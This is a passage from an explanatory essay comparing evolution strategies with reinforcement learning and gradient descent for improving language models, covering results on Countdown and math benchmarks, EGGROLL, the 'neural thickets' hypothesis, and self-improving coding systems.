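Other researchers have returned to mutating the weights themselves. After pretraining, developers usually use reinforcement learning to improve a language model at particular tasks. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies instead. They mutated all of a model's weights, up to 8 billion, and used only 30 mutants in each step.

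They tested the method on Countdown, a number puzzle. Given 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, the model could answer 3 × 5 + 9. The score depends only on the model's complete answer. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with the best result from three versions of reinforcement learning:

| Model | Before | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
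| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution outperformed reinforcement learning on every model, although Qiu and colleagues had tuned the latter's settings separately for each one. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) disputes the size of this advantage. In its experiments on the Qwen 1.5B and Llama 1B models, evolution came within three or four percentage points of GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and was not clearly better. The paper also reports that evolution caused catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

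Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, found a way to test far more mutants. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has almost 17 million entries, and an ordinary mutation needs a random number for each. Their method, EGGROLL, draws only one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each and multiplies them to fill the table. For very large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that for a table of this size, the shortcut increases the squared noise by only about 0.1%.

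Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to improve a model with 14 billion weights. After 12 hours on 32 graphics processors, its score rose from 13% to 30% on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 competition. Kaya and Hashemi then made the method more efficient by comparing each mutant with the average of the others, which removed the need to test an opposite twin. In 14 comparisons that gave both methods the same time, their version was significantly better in 11 and significantly worse in none.

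EGGROLL also trained a small language model from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 mutants per step. The model predicted text slightly better than a network trained by gradient descent, with an error of 3.40 bits per character against 3.58. But evolution used about 180 times as much processor time, and the two networks were of different types, so the better score may not be due to the training method. The result does show that random mutation can train at least a small language model without backward passes.

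Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 mutants, which is surprising. According to Kaya and Hashemi's formula, even 30 pairs would leave noise about 16,000 times as large as the gradient in a model with 8 billion weights. One explanation comes from Gan and Isola (2026), who argue in *Neural Thickets* that pretraining brings a large model to a point where many small random changes make it better at some task.

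They measured this by adding random noise to models of different sizes. The larger the model, the more likely a random change was to improve its score. Most of these changes helped with some tasks and hurt others. Gan and Isola then tried a method even simpler than evolution. They made thousands of random variants, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. For models of up to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning and evolution strategies with the same training computation. But answering a question took 50 times as much computation, and some of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

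A smaller experiment shows what pretraining contributes. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue curves of many shapes, then tested random variants of it on a straight line. Some variants continued the line well. Without pretraining, small random changes barely affected the output, and none of 1,000 variants came close. A network trained only on straight lines was already so good that mutation could not improve it.

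Gan and Isola conclude that once a model is well pretrained, it hardly matters whether people improve it by gradients, evolution or guessing. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) notes that gradient methods still dominate this stage in practice.

### Does this vindicate the 1990s?

In the 1990s, people who hoped to evolve a mind expected blind mutation and selection to produce intelligence from scratch. Most of these newer systems start with a language model that has already learned to write code or answer questions through gradient descent on human text. Their success therefore provides little evidence about whether evolution could have produced such a model. EGGROLL's small language model started from random weights, but it also learned from human text, and the experimenters scored every prediction. Nobody had a comparable source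 of feedback for the artificial creatures of the 1990s.

Sarkar and colleagues also proved that when the mutations are small enough, evolution strategies in very large networks approach ordinary gradient descent. Their method is useful when a gradient is unavailable or takes too much memory to compute, but it succeeds largely because it approximates gradient descent, which the enthusiasts of the 1990s hoped to do without.

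The systems that rewrite code are harder to classify. One view is that evolution now serves as an outer loop around a learning system, roughly as Clune proposed. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine keep many candidates, vary them and select among them by results. A genetic algorithm does not have to make its changes blindly, and Koza's programs also evolved from ingredients that people had chosen.

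The other view is that "evolution" has become a label for guided trial and error. Natural mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs, but an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine examines its failures and decides what to fix. Turing's method for improving a child machine was similar. The language model also avoids much of Minsky's mesa problem, because it does not change code at random. Koza's group tested millions of circuits to find one filter, while the Darwin Gödel Machine made only 80 new agents. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but such a short search could not get far without well-chosen changes.

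One way to decide between these views is to remove parts of a system and see how much worse it performs. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that had no archive and always modified its latest agent. It did worse than the full system, which suggests that keeping a varied population helps even when a language model proposes the changes. They did not test random edits in place of the language model, but the AI Programmer, which evolved code without one, was extremely slow to produce programs that printed even short phrases.
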